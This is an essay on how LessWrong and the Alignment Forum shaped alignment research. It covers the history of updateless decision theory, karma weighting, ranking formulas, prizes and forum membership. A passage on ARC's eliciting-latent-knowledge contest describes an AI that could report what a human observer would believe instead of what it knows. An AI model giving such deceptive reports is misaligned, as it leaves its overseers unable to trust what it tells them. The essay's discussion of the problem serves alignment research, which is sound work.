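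### How updateless decision theory came together

Dai's own example is a good test of his case because so much of the discussion survives. Timelines Wiki lists a July 2002 mailing list message by Hal Finney whose ideas Dai later judged "pretty close" to some of those behind timeless decision theory. Four years later, in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, Dai (2006) presented the early version of updateless decision theory, asking subscribers to everything-list to imagine a decision maker as a piece of mathematics. It would identify the structure corresponding to itself, find the larger structures that contain it, decide which of them it cares about, work out what each option would imply in each one, and choose the option whose consequences it prefers overall.

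Six people replied within two days. Brent Meeker objected that the decision maker seemed to be both a mathematical structure and somebody outside it. Dai answered that an agent cannot deduce its own decision in advance, because if it could, one could build an AI that deduces its decision and then does the opposite. Most of the others discussed whether physical existence differs from mathematical existence, the question Dai had opened with. Nobody offered a decision problem to test the procedure on.

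Vladimir Nesov posted a thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging* on LessWrong in March 2009. In it, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. In the version that Dai later wrote as a short computer program, an AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have handed over the $100 on heads.

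An AI that sees heads and updates on what it sees will refuse, since paying would leave it with nothing instead of $100. But before the toss, a policy of refusing is worth $100 either way, while a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050. The AI that pays does far better on average, although on heads it knowingly gives away $100 for nothing.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* gave a general rule that pays. Dai wrote it because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish timeless decision theory soon, and he described the post as a synthesis of ideas from the forum with a few of his own. The AI's program receives an input *X* and must return an output *Y*. It asks what would follow, as a matter of logic, if its program and every equivalent one returned *Y* on that input. The AI then picks the *Y* with the highest value of

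Σ *P*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*E*) *U*(*E*)

where *E* runs over the possible histories of the world (or of all the worlds the AI cares about), *P*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*E*) is the probability of a history given that the program returns *Y*, and *U*(*E*) is how much the AI values it. The AI never throws away the worlds that its observations rule out, which is where "updateless" comes from.

Dai also checked that the rule behaves sensibly in ordinary cases. If an AI must predict draws from an urn with five red and five white balls, the rule gives red a probability of 1/2 and then, after one red ball, 4/9, as normal updating does. He acknowledged two large gaps. He assumed a "mathematical intuition" that could estimate logical consequences, and he had no method for translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

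In LessWrong comments that summer, participants worked out who deserved the credit. Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on possibly solving a problem he had listed as open, and tentatively attributed the coin puzzle to Gary Drescher. Dai corrected him, saying that both the puzzle and the idea of not updating were Nesov's. Dai took credit for "understanding what he was talking about" and for restating it more clearly. Nesov had been promoting the idea for months in scattered comments, but Dai told him that readers almost needed to have had the idea already to follow them. Drescher then pointed to a similar case in his 2006 book, *Good and Real*. He thought Nesov's version was better because it used one simulation instead of two and simply told the agent how the coin had landed.

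Nesov also described the approach as choosing "a strategy as a whole". Dai's August rule did not quite do that, because it chose an output only for the input that had arrived. Suppose two copies of a program receive the inputs 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. A copy that considers only its own input has to guess how the program will answer the other input, and may guess wrong. After the February 2010 fix, the program instead compares all four possible policies, each of which assigns an answer to both inputs. Two of them win, "A on 1, B on 2" and the reverse, and the copies get the prize as long as they break the tie in the same way.

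McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, put the corrected version into three pages. For every possible rule *f*, the program calculates

*EU*(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*)

where *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of history *E* if the program follows *f*. It finds the best rule once and then applies it to whatever input arrives. This is much easier to use than the original post and its comments, which together run to about 126,000 characters.

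But McAllister's reference list includes only Dai's two posts and omits Nesov and Drescher. LessWrong's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, also credits Dai with inventing the theory. Anyone who wants to know where the central idea came from has to read the comments, where Dai himself gives most of the credit to others.

A paper would also have left out Dai's failed attempts. In the thread about cooperating AIs, he imagined two programmers playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma through their machines. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Dai thought human players would defect and would therefore want AIs that defected too, but he disliked adding special exceptions to an AI's code. He tried the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". One commenter objected that the creator was running a brain,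 not a decision theory. Another argued that the programmers' choices were hardly independent if they were all reasoning about the smart thing to do.

Dai answered with the example of a player whose brain lesion makes him defect while everyone else cooperates, and who "would take everyone else's lunch money". Someone replied that this player just got lucky, and that nobody can profit by deciding to have a lesion. Dai came to accept that two human players might cooperate, though he still thought it unlikely. A later researcher with the same idea can find the objections to it in a few minutes if they know the thread exists.

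The change of audience explains the progress between 2006 and 2009 better than the use of threads does. Subscribers to everything-list had joined to discuss whether all possible worlds are real, whereas LessWrong's readers were already arguing about Newcomb's problem and had Nesov's puzzle to test proposals on. The effect of open comments is easier to see in smaller things. Dai could recover an idea from comments that few people had understood, and Drescher could join the discussion of a problem close to one in his own book. On the private email list on decision theory, which existed by the following spring, Dai could still have recovered the idea, but Drescher probably could not have joined the discussion.

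### The cost of writing everything down

At a research retreat in 2019, Dai noticed that most of the alignment researchers there rarely or never commented on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and he asked online why. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replied that commenting takes far more effort than talking. Shah had recently been discussing measures of an AI's impact with Alex Turner in a comment thread, and they had switched to private messages. He estimated that they reached the same level of shared understanding about five times faster than they would have with the usual long comments.

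Another participant asked which of four things had made the difference: privacy, the format (a single column and a small text box), the absence of other people talking, or the speed of replies. Shah mainly credited the speed. He said privacy and the format had helped somewhat, but the absence of other people had not helped at all. He explained that people expect a comment to have some depth and to justify each claim. In messages, he could state claims without justifying them, as long as Turner understood, and explain only the ones they disagreed about.

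This is one person's guess, comparing one conversation with a comment thread that never took place, and it doesn't account for other readers. Shah doubted that he would understand the messages two months later and called the conversation "uniquely bad" for introducing new people to the field, though he posted a summary afterwards. The justifications that make comments slow to write are largely for strangers, so the true saving depends on how many strangers would have read the thread and learned from it.

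Others described the burden of writing for a permanent record. One complained that the site's culture expects people to refer to posts forever, and "it's hard to write for the ages". Another said that hasty comments would contain errors that listeners forgive in conversation but readers might not. Criticism that misses the point also creates work, because bystanders may take silence to mean that the author has no answer. But one commenter found it more tiring to talk about a technical subject than to write about it, and another thought it easier to get to the bottom of a disagreement online, because people can keep changing the subject when they talk.

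### Cheaper formats and later summaries

LessWrong users can have a page for brief, unfinished thoughts, where less is expected of a post and others reply in threads. People use these pages for theory; in 2024, comments on two of them linked to Dai's 2009 post. Dai's own page, *Wei Dai's Shortform*, also shows a limit of the format. A reader there complained that people gain status from posts but hardly any from comments, and that it is harder to write a post whose main point is that somebody was careless. Dai replied that many of his early posts had made that point about Yudkowsky.

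Question pages rest on a different idea, that finished work discourages replies. A contributor to the 2019 discussion had noticed that musicians on Reddit get few comments when they post a song and more when they ask for help. Another suggested that a question gives people an excuse to guess. Both points are plausible, but neither person had compared questions with posts on the same subject. *Intellectual Progress via LessWrong*, Ruby's page of links, lists a question that drew 287 comments, but that question was about how people felt about LessWrong itself. A question about which Alignment Forum posts to review drew 20 comments.

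Published dialogues come closest to what Shah described. Two people write in turn or at the same time, and other readers see the result as a post. In 2023 LessWrong added a feature for finding dialogue partners. Ruby's page shows that the announcement received a score of 107 and 22 comments, which measure interest in the feature but not the dialogues that came out of it. People can also publish a private exchange after the fact. For *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, one participant copied a conversation between staff of MIRI and Open Philanthropy to LessWrong in case others found it useful, and added definitions of the rival theories at the top. This took one person a little editing, and the others didn't have to write for the public.

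Distillation, the rewriting of a long discussion as a shorter and clearer account, has the best-documented record, and it is mixed. In 2019 a member of LessWrong's team expected the site to make a serious effort within a year to simplify the process. A year later, a user who had set a calendar reminder asked about the effort, having seen no sign of it. A developer replied that he had tried several interfaces for condensing comment threads and found them all "too clunky and messy". The team had worked on a wiki, edited transcripts and a yearly review of old posts instead. One colleague spent some hours summarising discussions by hand and published a summary of the comments on *What Failure Looks Like*, a much-discussed post about how AI might go wrong.

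The method works when a capable person does it, but such people are hard to find. When someone proposed hiring note-takers for researchers' conversations, another participant relayed the objection that anyone able to write a good summary would soon have more important work to do.

One summary of a theory may not be enough. *Another attempt to explain UDT* appeared in November 2010, 15 months after Dai's original post, and its title suggests it was not the first. McAllister's three-page summary followed in 2011. A January 2021 request for suggestions on which lines of thought to distill linked to Dai's original post again. In March 2024, readers were commenting on a new history of the theory, labelled part one of ten.

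## Karma, ranking and prizes

Votes on LessWrong largely determine which posts people find and can reply to. Authors can also see from the votes whether readers wanted their work. Both effects depend on how much each vote counts and how quickly a post falls in the ranking.

### What a vote is worth

Every vote on the old LessWrong counted one point. The rebuilt site gives heavier votes to people with more karma, and since 2018 it has offered a choice between an ordinary vote, cast with one click, and a strong vote, for which the user holds the button down. A reference page by jimrandomh, one of the site's developers, gave these weights in April 2025 (some intermediate steps are left out here):

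| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Above 100 karma, a user's strong vote gains a point each time their karma roughly doubles. An ordinary vote could once be worth 3 points, but the developers capped it at 2 in February 2020. They didn't limit how many strong votes a person could cast, and hoped that good faith and the slight inconvenience of holding down the button would keep strong votes rare. One user objected that this rewards people who ignore the hint to use them sparingly.

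Authors also vote for themselves automatically. At first this was a strong vote, so a well-known author's comment started several points ahead of a newcomer's, and a reader complained that a typical score reflected who wrote the comment more than what anyone else thought of it. *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) made the automatic vote an ordinary one.

An omega marks the separate Alignment Forum score, and a member's vote changes both that and the ordinary one, according to LessWrong's FAQ.

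In January 2022 the developers tried out new kinds of vote in a discussion thread, *Open Thread* (2022), and on 24 June they added a separate vote for agreement to all new comment threads. Readers can now upvote a comment as worth reading and also mark it as wrong. Agreement votes do not count towards anyone's karma.

Some users disliked the change. One thought agreement should affect the order of comments, since he would rather recommend a comment he believed. Another feared that people who could click "disagree" would no longer bother to write why. That would be a loss in a field that settles questions by argument, though nobody seems to have counted replies before and after the change. The new vote also applied only to comments, so the score of a research post still mixes "this is right" with "people should read this".

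### How a post sinks

According to the FAQ, the front page ranks recent posts by the formula used on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. amix (2013), in *Hacker's news ranking algorithm*, gives it as

score = (*P* − 1) / (*T* + 2)<sup>*G*</sup>

where *P* is the post's points, *T* is its age in hours, and *G*, called gravity, is 1.8. Subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) describes a more complicated version, which raises the votes to the power 0.8 and severely penalises "controversial" stories once they have 40 comments.

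Suppose two posts go up at the same moment. One is a short, accessible essay that people can read and vote on within minutes. The other is a long proof that takes most of its readers several days. After a week they have almost the same number of points. Suppose too that another post appears every three hours, and that each of these has 21 points from the start. With Hacker News's gravity, the two posts fare as follows (scores multiplied by 1,000):

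| Age | Essay: points | Score | Place | Proof: points | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 41 | 113.5 | 7th | 11 | 28.4 | 15th |
| 3 days | 51 | 21.6 | 16th | 26 | 10.8 | 24th |
| 7 days | 53 | 5.0 | 34th | 51 | 4.8 | 36th |

A LessWrong user once counted about 15 rows in the front-page list. If that count is right, the proof is in the last row after a day and off the list by the third day, before most of the people who could judge it have finished reading it. It would need about 229 points to return to 15th place after a week.

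The votes are invented, and real posts don't start with 21 points. LessWrong could also use a lower gravity than Hacker News, which would keep posts with many points up longer. With *G* = 1.2, the essay would be 6th, 12th and 26th, and the proof 17th, 22nd and 28th. The lower gravity helps the essay stay on the page for three days, but it does nothing for the proof when it most needs readers, because the proof's points come late.

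Readers can also find posts through a "Recent Discussion" feed, which lists posts by their latest comments, so one reply can bring an old post back into view. Moderators pick about three posts a week to feature and email to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025. A difficult post can therefore get a second chance, but only if someone replies to it or a moderator can tell that it is good.

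LessWrong's team came to dislike the formula too. In *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, they explained that the formula shows people almost only recent posts, which keeps discussion centred on them. They had already boosted posts about rationality and how the world works by default, when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else. An alignment post therefore ranked below a boosted post with the same points and age, unless the reader changed the settings.

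Under the new default, half the list still came from the old formula and half from a commercial recommendation engine. In early tests, people clicked on the engine's choices 20–30% more often than a control group clicked on the posts it was shown, but the engine was picking the posts with the most provocative titles. Votes did not correct this, because people voted for such posts at least as much as for others. The team eventually required half the recommendations to be more than a year old. That is probably good for old theoretical work, but the engine learned from clicks, reading and votes, so it had little data on posts that few people opened in their first week.

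### Evidence from other sites

A high score might attract further votes simply because people can see it. Vote counts alone cannot establish this, because good posts would also keep attracting votes. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested the effect in a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. They altered the comments' initial ratings at random, giving some an extra upvote and some an extra downvote.

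In an experiment reported by MIT News, the next person to see a comment that had been given an extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untouched comment. Comments given the extra upvote ended with ratings 25% higher on average. An extra downvote also drew more downvotes, but it drew even more corrective upvotes, and on average it made no lasting difference. Taylor, one of the experimenters, adds in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that the votes did not seem to attract a different kind of voter. At least some of the effect came from people judging the same comment differently.

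The effect may be larger on LessWrong, because the experimenters added a single vote, while one early strong vote from a reader with 25,000 karma adds 10 points. But herding appeared only under politics, business, and culture and society, and not under economics, IT and general news. A post on decision theory is more like the second group. Some LessWrong users also upvote a comment only if its score is below what they think it deserves, which would cancel an early lead. The experiment shows that herding can happen on a site like this, but it gives little idea of how much to expect in a technical thread.

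The evidence on position is more relevant here because it concerns theoretical physicists. Every weekday, arXiv lists new papers roughly in order of arrival, so papers submitted just after the 16:00 deadline appear at the top of the next day's list. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) compared papers' positions in the list with their citations several years later. Their main sample was 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004.

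Papers at the top were cited much more, but mostly because their authors had aimed for the top. Papers submitted in the first ten minutes after the deadline got a median of 20 citations, against 9 for those submitted more than half an hour after it. Presumably people aimed for the top with papers they thought were good, and they were often right. To isolate the effect of position, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that had reached the top by accident, on days when few others were submitted early.

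| Field | Accidentally at the top: median citations | Lower in the list: median citations |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics (places 1–3, against 10–40) | 12 | 9 |
| High-energy theory (place 1, against 5–10) | 11 | 8 |
| High-energy phenomenology (place 1, against 5–10) | 12 | 7 |

Accidental placement at the top also brought more downloads in the first days or weeks. A paper's place in the list lasts one day and leaves no trace on the site, so its effect on citations years later is surprising. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that a few extra readers lead to a few early citations, which lead to more.

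Nobody assigned the places at random, and the follow-up complicates the picture. Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, found that papers at the very end of the two high-energy lists also did better than those in the middle, perhaps because readers' attention returns when they see the end coming. Some readers also used a page that showed the list in reverse. Papers from Asia, which received fewer citations overall, tended to fall in the middle because of the time difference. But among European papers in high-energy theory alone, the accidental first place still had a median of 12 citations against 8 in the middle. (Among North American ones it was 12 against 11.)

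The arXiv result probably carries over to a small expert forum better than the voting experiment does. High-energy theorists read dense mathematical work by people they often know, and the order of their list mattered even though it averaged only about 13 papers a day, few enough for a conscientious reader to get through. On LessWrong, a low-ranked post can drop off the page altogether. But forum posts rarely collect many citations, and their position depends partly on merit, so the sizes of the arXiv effects can't be transferred.

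### A theory without comments

In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor published "Infra-Bayesian physicalism: a formal theory of naturalized induction" on the Alignment Forum. Naturalised induction, the first of the four problems in MIRI's agenda, is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself. Infra-Bayesianism, their earlier theory, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and has the agent prepare for the worst one in the set. The new post applied this theory to an agent that has to work out which computations the physical world is running, including its own program.

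More than five weeks later it had no comments. Kosoy mentioned this on a weekly call of alignment researchers and seemed disappointed. Another participant was struck that the first formal decision theory to deal with a problem open for years had received no response, and wrote *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*. This participant searched about 200 Alignment Forum posts for research that was more than two weeks old and had at least 20 points, but had no comments there and no links from other people's posts. The search found several, though the participant did not think that all of them were important and acknowledged that some might be so clear and self-contained that readers had nothing to add.

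Two readers with 25,000 karma each can supply all twenty points with one strong vote apiece, so a post might pass the test because just two people admired it or its author.

The post suggests three reasons why nobody replied to Kosoy and Diffractor: the holidays, the mathematics, and the post's disappearance from the front page. Under Hacker News's formula, a five-week-old post needs more than 500 times as many points as a day-old post to rank equally, so by January nobody would have come across this one by chance.

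But one reader's reply suggests that visibility was not the first obstacle. The reader had seen the post and wanted to look into it, but put it off because of its "dense, novel math notation" and then forgot. They also had a new baby and a paper to revise for reviewers. They thought a comment summarising the main idea would have helped.

This reader put the post off because it was difficult, then never came back to it because the ranking had pushed it out of sight, where nothing reminded them of it. The holidays can account for a couple of quiet weeks but not for five, and they cannot explain why posts from other times of year were quiet too. Difficulty seems the most important of the three causes, because an easy post would have drawn its comments in the first day or two, while it was still near the top, whatever the season. Nobody has yet run a fair test, which would compare hard posts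 that moderators featured with equally hard ones that they passed over.

Readers proposed several remedies. Authors could flag a post as needing feedback, and the site would return it to the front page at intervals until somebody replied. To prevent overuse, each author might have only two or three flags at a time, or give up some of their own karma in exchange for comments. Another person asked whether a poor comment was better than none. The poster thought so, since what seems obvious to the commenter may be new to the author. This is sensible advice, because Dai's 2009 exchanges show that an author in this field can make good use of an imperfect reply.

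### Whose taste the score reflects

In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019), Dai asked why so many alignment researchers stayed away from the forums. His own guesses included downvotes and getting fewer upvotes than one feels one deserves. One researcher who mostly stayed away wrote instead that the scores interfered with his instincts about what was worth working on. He did not want to drift toward "LW average taste", which he did not think was very good, and he would rather the field gained people who worked out their own direction than people who followed what was popular on LessWrong.

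The worry is reasonable because scores arrive much faster than research results. Somebody working on a hard problem may wait a year to learn whether an approach works, but learns within a day that a post about it got 12 points, compared with 90 for last month's essay. Ignoring the scores completely would take unusual self-discipline. The objector also thought that the omega marks made the Alignment Forum's members look like officially approved experts, although he thought they represented one school of thought better than the field as a whole. Rohin Shah, who held a minority view on the forum, said he saw the majority's assumptions in the votes as well as in the posts and replies.

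Weighted votes can make this worse, because karma earned on one subject gives a user's votes more weight on every other. If a popular essayist with 25,000 karma and a mathematician with 90 both vote strongly on a proof, the essayist adds 10 points and the mathematician adds 2, even though the essayist may not have followed the argument. The separate Alignment Forum score partly fixes this because it excludes most of the essayists' votes.

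The developers wanted people who had earned the community's trust to have more influence than new arrivals, so that a sudden influx of users could not change what the site rewarded. They also thought the number of people who liked a post was a bad target, because aiming for it encourages writing that is provocative, partisan or merely inoffensive. One developer thought that those who had contributed most to the site's ideas should have the heaviest votes, and remarked that he had only helped to build the site and had not invented a decision theory. Dai had invented one, and would get a heavy vote under this system. The reasoning works well for authors like him, whose karma comes from the subject they are judging.

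Heavy votes can also be socially awkward. In a thread with two participants, a sudden change of 10 points leaves little doubt about who voted. One user with a heavy vote called this a disadvantage and became more reluctant to use the vote.

*Improving on the Karma System* proposed separating social reward from quality by adding a five-star rating. Another suggestion was to hide a comment's score until the reader had voted, then show something closer to an average than a total. An average would suit theoretical work better, because a total depends heavily on how many people saw the post. With an average, a difficult proof rated by four qualified readers could score as high as a popular essay. Four votes make a noisy average, though, and on a forum this small the voters might well be the author's colleagues.

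It is unknown how much karma changed what people worked on. The objector's testimony explains why one person stayed away, and people whose taste did shift may not have noticed. Researchers could investigate this by following individual authors to see whether they were less likely to return to a subject after a low score than after a high one.

### Mass downvoting

Some users of the old site also used votes to harass people they disliked, downvoting all their past comments regardless of content. In July 2014 a moderator banned one user for doing this to several people, but he came back repeatedly under new names. Moderators could not undo the votes, so the victims kept their reduced scores until the administrators gave up and disabled downvoting for everyone.

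The quarrels were mostly about politics and probably did not target theoretical alignment work, but that work could still have suffered indirectly. A newcomer who finds 40 old comments downvoted overnight cannot tell that one person did it, and may conclude that the whole community wants them to leave.

The rebuilt site strictly forbids mass voting, up or down, and voting from extra accounts. Moderators can remove a person's right to vote and undo their past votes. They rarely look at individual voting records, and only after several of them agree that a case warrants it. The site also automatically limits how often heavily downvoted people can post. This limit keeps out many poor posts, but a newcomer with an unpopular argument may have to wait before defending it.

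### Prizes

Prizes avoid one of karma's faults because the judges agree to read every entry, including the long ones. They also let a funder ask the whole forum a question.

Paul Christiano, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev announced the AI Alignment Prize, which Christiano funded, on LessWrong in November 2017. They had planned to award $5,000, but after receiving more than 40 entries in two months, they raised the total to $15,000 and split it among six winners. Scott Garrabrant won the first prize of $5,000 for a classification of the ways a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure. He and David Manheim later turned the classification into a paper.

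The fourth round closed at the end of 2018 with entries from only ten people, though it paid out $20,000. Alex Turner received $7,500 for work on penalising an AI's side effects, and Garrabrant and Abram Demski shared $7,500 for *Embedded Agency*. Ryan Carey and Dai received $2,500 each. The organisers then ended the prize because participation had been falling with each round.

The first round may have collected ideas that people had already had for years, which would explain some of the fall. The last round's winners are clearer evidence of what went wrong. Demski and Garrabrant worked at MIRI and would almost certainly have written *Embedded Agency* without the prize. If the prize was meant to produce new research rather than honour good research, the money spent on them had little effect.

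The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, asked the much narrower question of how to get an AI to report what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake that looks identical on camera. The AI may have worked out that this happened, and its owners want it to tell them. They could train it to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct. But an AI that reports what a person watching the camera would believe gets the same rewards as one that reports what it knows, at least in every case people can check.

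In January and February 2022 the center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposed training method that its researchers could not immediately defeat with a counterexample. It received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

No one solved the problem or won $50,000. Many proposals repeated approaches the center's researchers had already considered, but some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. The center grouped the proposals and published them with the objections to each, which gave later researchers a fuller record of failed ideas than most comment threads do.

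The two contests differed in too many ways to say which difference mattered. The second offered far more money, and the field had grown in the four years between them. But its format probably helped, because the center had published a long report explaining the problem from the beginning, and entrants knew exactly what would count as a failure. Someone with no reputation on the forum could take part without first learning what its readers liked.

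The researcher who objected to karma also disliked prizes, because he thought they might erode the habit of sharing ideas freely. Contests give people a reason to withhold half-finished ideas until they have entered them, and Dai's work on updateless decision theory depended on other people's half-finished ideas. But Dai also caught up on counterfactual oracles because of a contest.

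## Membership and promotion on the Alignment Forum

Anyone could enter the prize contests, but only members can post to the Alignment Forum without review. Everybody else needs a member or an administrator to approve their work.

### What happens to a newcomer's post

Suppose a graduate student with no connections in the field proves a small result about agents that predict one another. She registers on LessWrong and posts it there. A moderator reads it because it is her first post, then approves it. LessWrong's readers can vote and comment on it, but people who read only the Alignment Forum won't see it until someone promotes it there.

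Any Alignment Forum member can promote a comment from LessWrong to the Forum. The administrators say that members can promote posts too, but at one point only eight people could, including Habryka, Garrabrant, Demski and Shah. Other members could suggest a post, and Vaniver usually handled the suggestions. If nobody promotes a post, it stays on LessWrong and its writer doesn't find out why.

If someone promotes the student's LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum, the same text appears on both sites. LessWrong shows all the comments, while the Alignment Forum shows only those by members and the post's author, plus any others that somebody has promoted. A member who replies to a LessWrong comment from the Alignment Forum automatically promotes that comment. The student can reply under her own post on either site, but she still can't comment directly on other people's posts on the Alignment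 Forum.

Promotion affects how errors are caught. If a mathematician who isn't a member finds a hole in a proof and points it out on LessWrong, people reading the proof on the Alignment Forum won't see the objection until a member promotes or answers the comment.

### Who could become a member

In August 2021 the forum had about 50 to 100 members, and the administrators did not expect the number to grow quickly. By then several hundred researchers had contributed roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, so most contributors were not members.

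The Alignment Forum's administrators want several existing members to be excited about a person's work before they offer membership. Working on alignment professionally, even very well, is not enough. The recommended route is to write about alignment on LessWrong until members have promoted enough of that writing for the administrators to make an offer. An independent board, which includes representatives of the main alignment organisations, oversees major decisions about the forum.

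In practice, people also got in by other routes. A moderator once approved three or four old applications shortly before participants in MIRI's summer programme were due to publish their posts. When one of the new members asked why they had been accepted, the moderator mentioned good LessWrong comments, alignment work that the moderator already knew and liked, and attendance at certain events, a criterion that favours people with connections.

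IAFF let newcomers join directly but restricted the subjects they could post about. The Alignment Forum accepts anything from mathematical models of agency to strategy, but is more selective about members. IAFF's rules therefore made it the easier site to join for an unknown researcher with a theorem in decision theory. But newcomers struggled to get started there anyway, so letting them join directly didn't help much by itself.

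### Hase's three applications

Peter Hase (2021), in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, described trying to join the forum. Hase was partway through a PhD on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. In August 2020 he began a review of the field, which eventually summarized 70 papers. Owen Shen, already a member of the forum, joined him in writing it. Hase applied for membership twice that year, giving more detail about his research the second time, and heard nothing. In December Shen contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it to the Alignment Forum. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could post it there himself.

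Hase applied again, explained the collaboration, and again got no answer. In April 2021, after Shen had written to a moderator a second time, Hase finally learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong. The moderators offered to list him as a co-author and to promote his LessWrong comments. But he could not answer comments on the Alignment Forum version of his own review, so Shen handled the comments, corrections and updates.

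A week or two after the review appeared, Shen asked whether it had changed anything. A moderator said that the team would not make Hase a member and that his posts would do just as well on LessWrong. Nobody, it turned out, was responsible for admitting members. The moderator promised to raise the matter with the team, but soon wrote back that they were too busy for the next few weeks and that Shen and Hase should try somebody else. Hase published his complaint instead.

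Hase accepted a high standard, but he objected that outsiders could not find out what it was and that he could reach the moderators only through a friend. He thought the forum was losing people who would have improved its discussions. He also worried about what other AI researchers would think if they heard about this. He wrote that candidates for professorships already avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks because they knew that mentioning it would lose them the offer.

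Hase's remaining objections concerned LessWrong. He thought of it as a site about rationality and expected most newcomers to do the same, so he did not want an academic review to appear only there. He found it strange that people had to prove themselves in one community before they could take part in another. MIRI had heard similar objections from academics before it built IAFF. Hase also feared that the association with LessWrong could help politicise AI safety, as had happened with climate change. LessWrong prominently featured essays by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had become a figure in the culture war through a dispute with the New York Times. Hase acknowledged that he might be worrying too much about this.

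### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, apologised in the comments on Hase's post and conceded several points. The co-author problem was a bug. The software let a post's main author reply to comments, but nobody had extended this to co-authors. The application form was misleading, because the team kept applications as information for its next round of invitations and did not treat them as requests that needed an answer. Habryka also agreed that the link with LessWrong carried a risk to the field's reputation. The team had discussed this risk at length when starting the forum and decided to accept it.

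He attributed some of the delay to Shen's use of Facebook Messenger to contact a moderator who had little to do with the Alignment Forum. Messages sent through the site's chat button usually got a reply within 24 hours. Hase answered that he had never known it was a chat button. Shen had switched the button off years earlier and forgotten about it.

Habryka defended the restriction on membership. When his team was planning the forum, almost all the researchers they consulted said they would not take part in an open one, because the quality of open forums was so low. For those researchers, he wrote, the restriction was "almost the full value-add". He also compared members to curators or conference committee members. Because each member could promote other people's writing to the forum, the team invited only people whose judgement it trusted.

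Hase had suggested trial memberships. Habryka expected that people whose trial ended without an offer would be angry, even if the team had warned them clearly. He had felt that way himself after internships that he knew were unlikely to lead to a job. Trials and submission queues also both need moderators, and he estimated that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff. An author in a queue might spend dozens of hours on a post, wait days without a vote or a reply, and then have the post rejected. Authors who post on LessWrong get readers immediately, with promotion to the Alignment Forum as a possible bonus.

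Finally, Habryka thought that a fully separate site would never have reached critical mass. Many of the researchers he most wanted already read LessWrong, and few people regularly check several sites.

This last argument is the strongest, given how Arbital and IAFF had fared. The consultation is weaker evidence because the researchers the team consulted were presumably well established, so a high bar would hardly affect them. A newcomer might have answered differently. The objection to queues makes sense for most authors but not for Hase, who saw little reward in a post that only LessWrong's readers would see. Habryka later acknowledged this, and said that such authors got less certainty from his system than they would from an ordinary submission process.

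Hase also asked whether his record was good enough. Habryka called the review great but said the team had considered his record and decided that it was not. He acknowledged that the moderators might have a blind spot, because interpretability researchers could publish in computer science journals more easily than people in agent foundations could, so the moderators missed a lot of their work. He thought he might come to feel "really silly" about the decision. If he was right about the blind spot, a theorist with a comparable record may have had a better chance, because the moderators knew that literature, but this is only a guess from a single case.

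### Two meanings of "closed"

Part of the disagreement was about the word "closed". Hase used it to mean that a stranger had no working way to become a member, because nobody was processing applications. He thought Habryka used it to mean that the forum had a high bar for what readers see. A journal is closed only in the second sense, since anyone may submit a paper but the editors reject most submissions.

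Hase said that getting a safety paper into an AI conference and discussing it there had been easier than getting his review onto the Alignment Forum. Habryka agreed that the forum had a high bar but disagreed that it kept outsiders out. He thought that posting on LessWrong, and perhaps messaging an administrator, was equivalent to submitting a paper and much easier. (Even arXiv requires some new authors to get an endorsement from an established one.) He added that most journals have no comment section and that outsiders have little chance of joining a conference committee.

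Rohin Shah suggested that whether the forum seems open or closed depends on what one compares it with. It publishes the kind of conversation that researchers at a conference usually have in private, which makes it remarkably open. But it looks closed compared with the conference's published papers, because anyone may submit a paper. The first comparison suits most comment threads, but Hase's review was much more like a paper.

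The forum probably made the field easier to learn about. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both sites, estimates that in 2017 learning enough from public material to contribute to alignment took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all. It estimates that by 2020 many people could do it in 20 to 30 hours with the best posts. These are rough figures from an appeal for donations, but Lightcone also quotes Shah's judgement that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

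Taking part was harder, and Habryka's comparison with journals holds only if outsiders know what to do. One regular user of the Alignment Forum learned only from this discussion that members often promoted comments from LessWrong. An academic who followed a link to a post would probably try to comment on the spot, and the site mistakenly encouraged this by showing visitors who had not logged in a comment box with a submit button. If non-members wrote a comment and then logged in, the box disappeared and they had no obvious way to recover their text. Habryka called this a terrible experience and promised to fix it.

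### Haphazard promotion and the August 2021 change

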